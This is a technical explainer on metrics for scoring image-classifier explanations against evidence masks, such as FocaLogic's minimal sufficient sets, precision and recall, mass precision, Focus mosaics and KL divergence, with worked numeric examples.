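When the search cannot remove anything more from a picture, that picture is a minimal sufficient set. There may be several, because the result can depend on the order in which the search removes regions.

The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of regions, since each region is either present or absent. Seven regions allow 128 combinations, 20 allow about a million and 30 more than a billion. The search does not test all of them, because it stops removing regions from a picture once the model no longer gives it the label. But if the model keeps giving the label after many removals, the search still has to test a great many combinations.

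Zhao and colleagues reduce the computation by using a coarser segmentation, which lowers the average number of regions by 20% to 40%. They also combine every region smaller than a thousandth of the picture, along with any area that SAM left unassigned, into one region. This keeps the whole picture covered, but the search can then only keep or remove these areas together. For example, printed characters in the corner of an X-ray could end up in the same region as unrelated specks elsewhere.

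The third technique is beam pruning, which limits how many new pictures the search derives from each one it keeps. Zhao and colleagues report that with a limit of 10, running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions, while the measures stay similar. They switched pruning off in their main experiments. A pruned search can miss some minimal sufficient sets, and if it tries only some of the possible removals before it stops, it may also return a set from which a region could still be removed.

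The condition for keeping a picture is also weak, because the label has to stay the same but the model's confidence can fall. If the model gives "locomotive" a probability of 95% on the full picture, a reduced picture with 5% still qualifies as long as every other class scores lower. A classifier also assigns a label to a blank picture. If that label is "locomotive", the search could remove every region of a locomotive picture without changing the prediction. Running the model once on a blank picture would reveal this problem.

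### An example with seven regions

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with three minimal sufficient sets made from six numbered regions. The example below uses the same sets but adds a background region and made-up area shares, so that it can also be used to calculate the measures.

| Region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture's area | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

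The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 6} and {1, 4}. Each of the first two covers 25% of the picture, and {1, 4} covers 20%.

FocaLogic combines the sets into one logical expression by taking out whatever they share. Region 1 belongs to all three, which leaves {2, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 6} and {4}. Regions 2 and 3 belong to two of these, which leaves a choice between 5 and 6. The result is:

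1 AND (4 OR (2 AND 3 AND (5 OR 6)))

The pseudo-code in Zhao and colleagues' appendix stops earlier, as soon as no region is common to all the remaining sets. Followed literally, it would give 1 AND (4 OR (2 AND 3 AND 5) OR (2 AND 3 AND 6)), which is longer but logically equivalent.

Region 1 is in every set, so removing it alone from the full picture must change the label. Otherwise, an unpruned search would have continued from that picture and ended at a set without region 1. Adding regions to a set is not guaranteed to preserve the label. The expression, read as logic, implies that regions 1, 4 and 5 together preserve the label because 1 and 4 do, but a real classifier may change the label when region 5 is added, and the search may never have tested that combination.

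### What "minimal" means

Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that any combination outside the final list with fewer regions than a set on the list fails to preserve the label. Their example contradicts this. The search removes one region at a time, so it must have reached {1, 4} from a combination of three regions that preserved the label, such as {1, 2, 4}. That combination is not on the final list, because the search could still remove a region from it. It preserves the label even though it has fewer regions than {1, 2, 3, 5}, which is on the list.

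When nothing is pruned, the search does establish that no single region can be dropped from a set on the list without changing the label. A much smaller set may still produce the same label, even one inside the set that the search returned. Suppose the engine alone is enough for "locomotive", but the picture also contains a bridge in two halves. The model outputs "locomotive" when the engine appears with both halves and "pier" when it appears with only one. Removing any one of these three regions then changes the label, so the search would return all three as indispensable unless a different order of removal led it to the engine alone.

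An analyst can test for this by removing each pair of regions from each final set. A set of four regions has only six pairs, so the check takes little computation compared with the search. It doesn't test the effect of removing three or more regions at once.

### What fills the removed regions

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so something has to replace a removed region. Zhao and colleagues do not specify what they use, although the choice can change the sets. Black or grey areas create sharp edges, which *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes as salient features for a network. A black patch in the shape of an engine may also let the classifier recognise the engine. The cover placed over the garden spider even seemed to produce the label "garden spider" itself.

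Blurring avoids the hard edges but may leave information behind. The Oregon State group fills removed areas with a heavily blurred copy of the picture, and checks that the network's confidence in the class is close to zero when the whole picture is blurred. Without that check, the network could recognise a blurred locomotive in an area the analyst counts as removed.

Any filling produces pictures unlike the training data, and networks differ in how well they classify such pictures. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) cites an experiment that removed a random half of the regions in ImageNet pictures. Accuracy stayed at 70% for DeiT-S, a transformer, and fell to 0.1% for ResNet-50. So if the label changes after a removal, the network may have lost its evidence, or it may only handle missing regions badly.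 In the second case, the search will keep regions that the network did not need in the original picture.

A search that tries thousands of reduced pictures may also find some that keep the label by accident. Dividing the picture into large regions limits this risk because it leaves fewer ways for fragments to form an artificial pattern. Repeating the search with a second filling helps check the result, since a set of regions that keeps the label with both fillings is less likely to be a product of either.

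### Earlier searches and the size of the sets

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for sufficient sets before FocaLogic did. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, they introduced Structured Attention Graphs, diagrams that show several sufficient sets for a picture and how confidence falls as patches are removed from them. They divided each picture into a grid of 49 equal patches and called a set sufficient if the network kept at least 90% of its original confidence. They either set the removed patches to zero or heavily blurred them.

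Their search works in the opposite direction from FocaLogic's. It begins with single patches that an attribution map ranks highly, adds one patch at a time and continues with the combinations that give the highest confidence. This takes little computation when a few patches are enough. But a patch added early may become unnecessary once others are added, so minimality has to be checked separately.

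About 80% of ImageNet pictures had a sufficient set of at most 10 patches, or roughly 20% of the area. When Shitole and colleagues instead selected 10 patches with Grad-CAM, the patches were sufficient for only about 50% of pictures. These tests used VGG, an older convolutional network.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that about 30% of pictures had more than one sufficient set when two sets could share no more than one patch. Shitole and colleagues also report an average of 4.51 such sets per picture for their widest search, but the 30% figure is safer because that average does not fit their own count, in which 59% of pictures had only one.

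A single map can mislead people about pictures with several sufficient sets. The Oregon State group asked participants to predict how a network would respond when parts of such pictures were covered. Grad-CAM maps did not significantly change their performance, while Structured Attention Graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%. Participants who saw the graphs took about 70% longer.

Jiang and colleagues applied the same kind of search to 13 networks and the first 5,000 pictures of ImageNet's validation set, using blur to fill in the removed patches. They also removed more patches from each sufficient set and counted the smaller combinations that kept at least half of the original confidence. The table gives averages for six of the networks.

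| Network | Type | Sufficient sets | Patches per set, out of 49 | Smaller combinations with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older convolutional network | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-D | Convolutional network with newer training | 9.88 | 6.02 | 332 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
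| DeiT-S | Transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if it bases its decision on many parts together and loses confidence gradually as they disappear, and disjunctive if it can rely on any of several small combinations. The last column separates the networks most clearly. The number and size of the sets separate them less clearly, since ResNet-50 has fewer sets than Swin-T and sets almost as large as those of DeiT-S.

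Further tests suggested that normalisation layers, which rescale values inside a network, were the most important cause. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, made networks less compositional, while layer and group normalisation made them more compositional. The choice between convolution and attention mattered less than Jiang and colleagues had expected.

Zhao and colleagues use "compositional" differently from Jiang and colleagues. They apply it to a model with high precision, low recall and high focus divergence, meaning that its minimal sufficient sets lie on different parts of the object. This is closer to what Jiang and colleagues call disjunctive.

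In all 13 networks, the average set had between 5.5 and 8.8 patches, or 11% to 18% of the picture. If the object fills half of the picture, a set of eight patches can cover at most a third of it. We should expect low recall from such a search because it removes every part that isn't needed to keep the label, including parts that the model used when they were present. Grad-CAM can also give low recall, but for a different reason. Selvaraju and colleagues show a picture of two people in which the map covered their faces but missed their clothes, and they suggest that faces are the most distinctive part.

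The segmentation also limits how small the set can become. If SAM outlines a coffee mug as one piece, FocaLogic has to keep or remove the whole mug, and recall can reach 100% even if the handle alone would have been enough. If SAM separates the handle from the body, the search can discard the body and recall drops, although the model is the same. Zhao and colleagues show examples in which three segmentation settings gave similar regions and a plain grid of nine squares gave more variable ones. They note that finer segmentation lets the search narrow the region further. An analyst comparing recall between two models should therefore use the same segmentation for both.

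## Computing precision and recall

The analyst computes precision and recall from the sizes of the attended region A, the evidence mask G and their overlap A ∩ G. Vertical bars stand for size, usually the number of pixels.

- Precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|
- Recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

In an example image of 100 equal cells, the mask covers 20 cells, the attended region covers 15, and they overlap in 12. Precision is 12/15 = 0.80, so a fifth of the attended region lies outside the mask. Recall is 12/20 = 0.60, so the region misses two fifths of the mask.

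Either score is easy to maximise if the other is allowed to be low. A one-cell region inside the mask has a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.05. A region covering the whole image has a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.20.

Zhao and colleagues saw a case like the second when they trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, from scratch on ImageNet and tracked its scores over 50 passes through the training images. Recall was high even in the early passes. They suggest that the network at first focused on the entire image, so recall was high because the regions were large, not because the network had located the object.

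### One number for both

Intersection over union is the shared area divided by the combined area. In the example, it is 12/(15 + 20 − 12) = 12/23, or 0.52. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2|A ∩ G| / (|A| + |G|). Here it is 24/35, or 0.69. Medical imaging researchers usually call F1 the Dice coefficient.

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), where IoU is intersection over union. For a single image, the two therefore rank any set of regions in the same order, and reporting both adds no information. Their averages over many images can still rank two models differently.

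A combined score such as intersection over union does not distinguish low precision from low recall. A region of 10 cells that all lie inside the 20-cell mask has an intersection over union of 0.50, and so does a region of 40 cells that contains the entire mask. In the first case, the model appears to have relied on half of the object. In the second, it appears to have relied on the whole object and an equal area of background. An analyst who reports a combined score should therefore also report precision and recall.

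Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *SL-CBM* that the choice of score can change which model ranks higher. They built a classifier that first recognises named concepts, such as a horn, and then predicts the class from them. Because they thought large highlighted regions could inflate intersection over union, they added a score called Compact IoU, which is precision, the shared area divided by the area of the highlighted region. On the maps for individual concepts, an earlier model scored slightly higher on intersection over union (17.1% against 16.2%), but the new model scored higher on Compact IoU (44.6% against 39.3%).

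Those percentages cannot be compared directly with precision in other work, because Zhang, Cheng and their colleagues also weighted every score by classification accuracy. Two models with identical overlap would get different scores if one classified more images correctly.

### A curve over thresholds

When the attended region comes from an attribution map, its size depends on the threshold. If the analyst lowers the threshold in the 100-cell example until the region has 40 cells, 18 of them in the mask, precision falls from 0.80 to 0.45 and recall rises from 0.60 to 0.90, although the model and the map are the same. The table shows the results for this map at three other thresholds.

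| Cells in the region | Cells shared with the mask | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Recall never falls as the region grows. Precision usually falls, but it can rise for a while if the map's highest point lies outside the mask and the next cells added lie inside it.

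If an analyst quotes only one row of this table, readers cannot check the choice of threshold, so it is safer to plot precision against recall for many thresholds. If one model's curve lies above another's at every level of recall, the ranking doesn't depend on the threshold. If the curves cross, one model is better when the region is small and the other when it is large. The analyst then has to say which case matters for the task.

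A related plot, the ROC curve, shows recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of the background that the region covers. When the mask is small, this rate can be low even if much of the region is background. The 40-cell region covers 22 of the 80 background cells, a false positive rate of 0.28, but its precision is only 0.45 because more than half of its cells are background.

Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used precision, recall and ROC curves to compare nine attribution methods on computer-drawn pictures of cells from ten classes. Some classes differed only in a detail, such as a bar across a round cell. The masks therefore mark the distinguishing features and the rest of the cell as separate levels, and Tjoa and Guan adapted precision and recall to distinguish between them. A map that highlights only the plain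 part of the cell has perfect precision against the whole cell but zero precision against the bar, the only feature that separates the two classes.

Some maps are so flat that any threshold is close to arbitrary, because it separates patches with nearly equal values. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, measured how flat the attention maps were in models that answer questions about images of tissue. They computed the entropy H of the attention over the image patches and took exp(H) as the effective number of patches that receive attention. A model that divided its attention equally among 50 of 100 patches would have an effective number of 50. In every model they tested, the effective number exceeded 90% of the total number of patches.

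One comparison used intersection over union and recall to evaluate Patho-R1-7B, a model further trained on pathology, against the general model it was based on. The specialised model's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points higher on one test. On a separate set of images with marked regions, its attention recall was 10.5 points lower and its intersection over union 3.7 points lower. These results are a reason not to infer better use of the image from better answers. They are weaker evidence that the specialised model uses the image less, because attention weights are only part of what each patch contributes.

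### FocaLogic's averages

FocaLogic has no threshold to vary, but an image can have several minimal sufficient sets. Zhao and colleagues compute precision and recall for each set and average the results:

- Precision = (1/|V|) Σ S(v ∩ G) / S(v)
- Recall = (1/|V|) Σ S(v ∩ G) / S(G)

V is the collection of minimal sufficient sets, |V| is the number of sets in V, v is one of them, and S gives the area of the regions in a set. The sums run over all sets in V.

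The picture with seven regions had three minimal sufficient sets. Suppose regions 1 to 4 form the evidence mask, which then covers 0.30 of the picture.

| Minimal sufficient set | Area | Area inside the mask | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 5} | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| {1, 2, 3, 6} | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| {1, 4} | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Average | | | 0.87 | 0.67 |

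The model can use every part of the object even though the average recall is 0.67. The first two sets leave out region 4 and the last leaves out regions 2 and 3, but together the three sets cover the whole mask. Merging them into one region before scoring would give a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The average describes a typical set that is enough for the label, while the merged region includes everything the model can use in some combination. An analyst comparing FocaLogic with a single attribution map should decide whether the map is meant to match a typical set or the merged region.

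The average also gives every set the same weight, so near-duplicates count repeatedly. The first two sets differ only in which background region they contain, 5 or 6. If the segmentation had produced four interchangeable background regions of that size instead of two, four sets would have a precision of 0.80 and one would have 1.00. The average would drop from 0.87 to 0.84, even though the model needs no more background than before.

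### Mass precision and its other names

Mass precision uses the map's scores directly. If Rᵢ is the positive score of pixel i, then:

Mass precision = (sum of Rᵢ over the pixels in G) / (sum of Rᵢ over the whole image)

This quantity has several names. Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, a study of video classifiers, call it energy pointing, short for the energy-based pointing game. *Saliency Generation and Analysis (classification)* (2024), the manual for a medical image analysis package from the Idiap research institute, uses the term proportional energy. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, call it all-saliency precision.

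| Name | Used by | Evidence mask | Preparation of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance mass accuracy | Arras and colleagues | Exact outlines of rendered objects | Combines the colour channels into one non-negative score per pixel |
| Energy-based pointing game, or energy pointing | Trędowicz and colleagues | Boxes around hands and objects in video frames | Keeps positive scores only |
| Proportional energy | Idiap | Boxes drawn by people | Stores scores between 0 and 1 |
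| All-saliency precision | Faruqui and Dubey | All boxes for one finding, merged into one region | Scales each map to run from 0 to 1 |

Every row uses the same formula, but how the scores are prepared can change the result. Suppose each of the 20 mask cells scores 1.0 and each of the 80 other cells scores 0.8. Mass precision is then 20/84, or 0.24. Min-max scaling changes the scores to 1 and 0, which raises mass precision to 1.00. Scaling does not change mass precision if the map's lowest value is already zero, which is common with Grad-CAM.

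If an attribution method scores each colour channel separately, the analyst must combine those scores into one per pixel. For a pixel that scores 3 for red, −2 for green and 0 for blue, adding the channels gives 1, adding only the positive values gives 3, and adding the absolute values gives 5. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to combine them, so they tried ten and reported the one that gave each attribution method its best result on each measure. This treats the methods evenly in a benchmark, but in ordinary use an analyst has no benchmark for choosing the best option.

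Squaring the scores also raises mass precision when the strongest scores are inside the mask. If one mask cell scores 3 and three background cells score 1 each, mass precision is 3/6 = 0.50 before squaring and 9/12 = 0.75 after it. Studies that report "the share of attribution inside the object" are therefore comparable only if they prepared their maps the same way.

Faruqui and Dubey also report top-saliency precision, which is mass precision computed after discarding scaled scores below 0.5. It uses a threshold, as ordinary precision does, but still gives more weight to pixels with higher scores, as mass precision does.

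Mass precision shares the main weakness of precision, since a map that puts its entire score on one pixel of the object gets 1.00. Idiap's package therefore also computes the average saliency focus, which adds up the map's values inside the boxes and divides by the area of the boxes. If a map contains only zeros and ones, the average saliency focus equals recall, and proportional energy equals ordinary precision. The average saliency focus has the same weakness as recall, because a map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect score.

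Faruqui and Dubey use annotation coverage, a more lenient counterpart to recall. A box counts as covered if at least 1% of its pixels have a scaled score of 0.5 or more, and coverage is the share of boxes that are covered. This suits chest X-rays, where a box around a lesion also encloses normal tissue that should score low on a good map. But coverage could reach 100% even if the highlighted region only touches a corner of every box.

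Precision and coverage did not rise together in Faruqui and Dubey's results. They trained four networks to recognise 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays, with a penalty during training whenever the Grad-CAM map for an abnormality spread outside its boxes. For EfficientNet-B1, a convolutional network, the weakest penalty raised all-saliency precision from 0.140 to 0.553, but coverage fell slightly at some penalty strengths. More of the map lay inside the boxes, but it did not cover more of them. Faruqui and Dubey add that their scores measure agreement between Grad-CAM and the boxes, not whether the map is faithful. This caution is necessary because the training directly rewarded that agreement.

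### Rank accuracy and the pointing game

Rank accuracy makes the attended region A the same size as the mask G, so no threshold has to be chosen. Arras and colleagues take the |G| highest-scoring pixels as A and compute the share that lies in G. Because A and G are the same size, precision, recall and F1 are equal. In the 100-cell example, 14 of the 20 highest-scoring cells lie in the 20-cell mask, so rank accuracy is 0.70.

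Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixels' scores, so squaring or scaling the map doesn't change it. It also ignores how much the scores differ. A map in which the mask cells score a hundred times as much as the background gets the same rank accuracy as one in which they score 1% more.

Ties can distort the score when a map contains many zeros. If the mask has 20 cells but only 12 cells in the map have positive scores, the other eight places in the top 20 go to cells that score zero. Which cells fill them depends on how the software breaks ties, and a rule that happens to favour the mask would raise the score without any evidence from the map. Counting those eight places as misses prevents this.

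Rank accuracy selects as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains. If a dog's face is enough for the label but the mask covers the whole animal, the selection also has to include lower-scoring pixels. These may lie anywhere in the image, so the score can fall even when the map's highest-scoring pixels are on the face.

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel, so its result for a picture is the precision of a one-pixel region. Tjoa and Guan call it "extremely loose" because it counts a hit whenever that pixel is inside the mask, regardless of the rest of the map.

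Whether a map is a hit or a miss does not show how much of its total score falls inside the mask. For example, a made-up map on the 100-cell image that gives a score of 10 to one mask cell and spreads 90 evenly over the background is a hit, though its mass precision is 0.10. Another that gives 10 to one background cell and spreads 90 evenly over the mask is a miss, with a mass precision of 0.90.

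The same disagreement occurs with real methods. Trędowicz and colleagues compared attribution methods on VideoMamba, a network that classifies actions in video. They used 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames. MambaLRP, a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, placed its highest point inside a box in 90% of the frames, and their own method, READ, did so in 81%. On energy pointing, READ scored higher, with 0.86 against 0.81 for MambaLRP. The ranking on each measure was the same for a smaller and a larger version of the network.

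A likely reason is that READ produces more concentrated maps. It lowers a patch's score when different parts of the network disagree about it, and half of its total attribution fell on 1.9% of the patches, compared with 6.6% for MambaLRP. Removing faint background scores raises mass precision but doesn't help when a frame's highest point is in the wrong place. MambaLRP would therefore suit a user who looks only at the brightest spot, and READ would suit one who wants as little attribution as possible outside the boxes.

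### Focus and its mosaics

All these scores need a mask, which is often the most expensive part of the work. Arias-Duart and colleagues avoid that cost with Focus, which computes mass precision on their mosaics of two photographs from a target class and two from other classes:

Focus = (positive score on the two target photographs) / (positive score on the whole mosaic)

Each tile is a labelled photograph that fills a quarter of the mosaic. Because the labels are known, the two target tiles can serve as the ground-truth mask, and no one has to draw an outline. Arias-Duart and colleagues assume only that evidence for a class is more common in photographs with that label than in others.

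Each mosaic is a two-by-two grid of photographs that were not in the network's training data. The mosaics are 448 pixels wide, so each tile keeps the 224-pixel width that the networks were trained on. Apart from the borders between tiles, the network processes ordinary photographs at their usual size, which is an advantage over tests that blank out parts of the image.

The position of the tiles affects the score. In a test with Grad-CAM on a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, Focus tended to be higher when the two cat photographs were next to each other. This may be partly because a coarse map extends past a tile's border, which doesn't lower Focus if the neighbouring tile is also a cat. Arias-Duart and colleagues therefore place the photographs at random.

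The target tiles always cover half of the mosaic, so a map with no information about the class should average 0.5, whatever the objects' size. On 2,812 cat mosaics, Grad-CAM averaged 0.94 for the trained network and 0.49 for a network with random weights. This shows that the score depends on what the network learned, not just on which photographs Grad-CAM tends to highlight.

Focus scores also differ between attribution methods. Across three networks and four image collections, Grad-CAM's average was above 0.81 in 11 of the 12 combinations. The average for SmoothGrad, which averages the network's sensitivity to each pixel over noisy copies of the image, never exceeded 0.59. Arias-Duart and colleagues interpret values near 0.5 as a sign of near-random explanations. It is safer to conclude only that the map fails to separate one class from another, since it may still highlight features that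 the network uses.

The mask's coarseness is the main drawback for testing whether a model uses the right evidence. A network might recognise locomotives by their tracks, for example. Because the tracks are in the same tile as the locomotive, a map that highlights only the tracks gets a Focus of 1.00. Relying on tracks lowers the score only if another tile also contains tracks or something like them.

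Low Focus scores can help find features that a classifier confuses between classes. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, part of the attribution for "peacock" landed on the round scale on an iguana's cheek, which resembles the eye-shaped spots on a peacock's feathers. Focus was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for a mosaic in which that scale was hardly visible. To find such cases, Arias-Duart and colleagues build mosaics from pairs of classes, pick the pairs with the lowest average Focus, and have a person examine the best and worst mosaics. The same procedure suggested that a network had trouble recognising classrooms without tables.

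Focus has no counterpart to recall. If a network uses only one of the two target photographs, and all the positive attribution falls on that one, Focus is still 1.00. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest that negative attribution might be used to define a recall score, but leave this to future work. Until then, reporting the attribution for each target photograph separately would at least show when one of them receives no positive attribution.

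### From one image to a dataset

An analyst can average the scores of individual images or add up the areas across images before dividing, and the results may differ widely. Suppose the attended region in one image has 10 cells, all inside the mask, and the region in another has 90 cells, 9 of them inside. The average precision is (1.00 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55. Pooling the areas gives 19/100 = 0.19, because the larger region counts for more. The average better describes a typical image, while the pooled figure gives the share of the total attended area that lies inside the masks.

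The unit of counting can also differ within one study. Faruqui and Dubey average all-saliency precision over 1,561 image–abnormality pairs, but compute coverage over 3,647 boxes. An X-ray with ten boxes for one abnormality therefore counts ten times as much toward coverage as an X-ray with one box, although both count equally toward precision.

The average also depends on which images are included. Arras and colleagues scored only correct answers, while Faruqui and Dubey scored the map for every abnormality that was present, whether or not the network detected it. Scoring only correct answers is better for testing whether the network relied on the right regions to reach them. Scoring every abnormality also includes failures, in which the map may show little because the network found little.

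Some images have no score. Precision is undefined when the attended region is empty, which can happen in FocaLogic if the model gives the same label to a blank picture. Recall is undefined when the mask is empty, for example because no region from the first segmentation matched the labelled object. Mass precision is undefined when a map contains only zeros. Arras and colleagues found such maps with Grad-CAM and excluded them from their analysis. This is reasonable if the analyst reports how many there were, since a method that returns nothing on difficult images could otherwise appear more precise than one that returns a result for every image.

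## Computing divergence

"Divergence" can mean two quantities. Focus divergence shows whether a model has several alternative bases for its decision, while distributional divergence measures how far an attribution map is from the evidence mask.

### Focus divergence

Zhao and colleagues look at how consistently each region appears across the minimal sufficient sets of one picture. The calculation has three steps:

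1. For each region, record a 1 for every set that contains it and a 0 for every set that doesn't.
2. Compute the variance of these numbers. If a share p of the sets contains the region, the variance is p(1 − p). It is zero when all or none of the sets contain the region, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of them do.
3. Multiply each region's variance by the region's area, and add up the results.

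With Sᵢ for the area of region i, the formula is:

Focus divergence = Σ Sᵢ × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The picture with seven regions had the minimal sufficient sets {1, 2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 6} and {1, 4}.

| Region | Area | Share of sets that contain it | Variance | Area × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.022 |
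| 5 | 0.05 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0/3 | 0 | 0 |

Regions 2 to 6 cover 0.30 of the picture and each has a variance of 2/9, so focus divergence is 0.30 × 2/9 = 0.067. Two sets drawn at random with replacement differ, on average, over an area equal to twice the focus divergence, or about 13% of the picture.

Zhao and colleagues do not specify the unit of area or the type of variance. Their reported averages, between 0.04 and 0.08, suggest they measure areas as shares of the picture, since areas in pixels would give values in the thousands. The type of variance is harder to infer. Some software divides by the number of sets minus one instead of the number of sets, which would raise the result here from 0.067 to 0.10 and leave it undefined for a picture with one set. Groups should check that they use the same formula before comparing results.

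With the formula above, a picture with only one minimal sufficient set always has a focus divergence of zero, whether the set contains the whole locomotive or only the tracks. A low value is therefore not evidence that the model relies on the right region.

When areas are shares of the picture, focus divergence is at most 0.25, because no region's variance exceeds 0.25 and the areas add up to 1. It reaches 0.25 only if every region belongs to exactly half of the sets. Real values are usually much lower, because regions that no set contains add nothing. If a picture has k sets that do not overlap and each has area a, focus divergence is a(1 − 1/k), which is less than the area of a single set.

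### What else changes focus divergence

A picture with several instances of the class, such as the one with two coffee mugs, can have a high focus divergence even when the model has no fault. With three mugs, each filling 10% of the picture and each enough on its own for the label, the divergence is 0.10 × 2/3 = 0.067. This is the same value as in the seven-region example, where two of the three sets include background.

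Focus divergence is a sum over regions, so the analyst can distinguish these cases by adding up the contributions from inside and outside the evidence mask separately. With three mugs, all of the 0.067 comes from inside the mask. If regions 1 to 4 form the mask in the seven-region picture, 0.044 comes from inside it and 0.022 from the background.

The segmentation can also change the value even if the model stays the same. If SAM outlines a mug that fills 10% of the picture as one piece, there is one set and focus divergence is zero. If SAM separates the handle from the body and either is enough for the label, there are two sets and focus divergence is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. Merging regions can raise the value too. If regions 5 and 6 in the example were a single region, the sets would be {1, 2, 3, 5+6} and {1, 4}, and focus divergence would rise from 0.067 to 0.075.

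If a pruned search missed {1, 4}, the two remaining sets would differ only in regions 5 and 6, and focus divergence would drop to 0.025. Zhao and colleagues report similar averages with pruning, but averages can hide such changes in individual pictures. Shitole and colleagues use a search that returns at most w sets, where w is a beam width chosen in advance, so with a width of 1, focus divergence would be zero for every picture and model.

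An average over a dataset is similarly ambiguous. It can be 0.05 because every picture has a value of 0.05, or because half of the pictures have a value of 0.10 and the rest have only one set and therefore a value of 0. Reporting the share of pictures with more than one set distinguishes these cases.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence from the mask to the map

To compute a distributional divergence, the analyst first turns the map and the mask into probability distributions. Dividing each pixel's positive score by the map's total gives the map distribution P. The usual mask distribution Q is uniform, so each of the |G| pixels in the mask gets 1/|G| and every other pixel gets zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q to P is:

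KL(Q‖P) = Σ (1/|G|) × ln[(1/|G|) / Pᵢ]

The sum runs over the pixels in the mask. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical, and it has no upper limit. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms, so 0.87 nats is the same divergence as 1.25 bits.

This divergence contains mass precision. Let m be the mass precision of the map, and let pᵢ be the share of the score inside the mask that falls on pixel i. Then Pᵢ = m × pᵢ, and since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the formula splits into two terms:

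KL(Q‖P) = −ln m + Σ (1/|G|) × ln[(1/|G|) / pᵢ]

The term −ln m depends only on how much of the score lies inside the mask. The remaining term measures how unevenly the map covers the mask, and is zero only when every pixel in the mask has the same score.

Two maps on the 100-cell image with a 20-cell mask show the effect of uneven coverage. Both have a mass precision of 0.70, with the remaining 0.30 of the mass spread evenly over the background.

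- The even map gives each of the 20 mask cells a score of 0.035. The unevenness term is zero, so the divergence is −ln 0.70 = 0.36 nats.
- The uneven map puts 0.63 on half of the mask and 0.07 on the other half. The unevenness term is 0.51, so the divergence is 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87 nats.

Recall differs in the same way when the threshold is half the map's maximum. The even map keeps all 20 mask cells, for a recall of 1.0, while the uneven map keeps 10, for a recall of 0.5. But Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't predict the result at every threshold. At 10% of the maximum, the uneven map keeps exactly the 20 mask cells, while the even map keeps the whole image and its precision drops to 0.20.

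The same divergence can have different causes. An even map with a mass precision of 0.42 also has a divergence of 0.87 nats, although more than half of its score is on the background. Reporting the two terms separately distinguishes these causes and takes no extra work. The sum also doesn't depend on where the score outside the mask falls. A map with 0.30 of its score on the tracks has the same divergence as one with 0.30 spread over the sky if the two maps agree inside the mask.

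### The reverse direction and smoothing

Kullback-Leibler divergence is asymmetric. The reverse direction, KL(P‖Q), weights each pixel by its score in the map and divides that score by the pixel's value in the mask distribution. That value is zero outside the mask, so the reverse divergence is infinite if the map has any positive score there. This is the case for both maps above and for most real attribution maps.

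The forward direction is infinite in the opposite case, when a pixel inside the mask has a score of zero. This happens often with Grad-CAM maps, which can contain many zeros. Min-max scaling can also cause it if the map's lowest value lies inside the mask.

The order in which a paper writes the two maps does not reliably show the direction of the divergence. Bylinskii and colleagues write the predicted map first, while *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) writes the ground truth, a human gaze map, first. Both weight the sum by the ground truth, so they compute the divergence in the same direction, though details of smoothing differ.

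Smoothing prevents infinite values by adding a small constant to every pixel, but the choice of constant can determine most of the result. The 2026 gaze comparison uses 10⁻¹⁰. The MIT Saliency Benchmark, a public ranking of programs that predict where people look, uses about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, according to Bylinskii and colleagues. If a map on the 100-cell image puts 0.70 evenly on half of the mask, nothing on the other half and 0.30 on the background, the divergence is about 9.8 nats with the larger constant and 16.4 with the smaller one.

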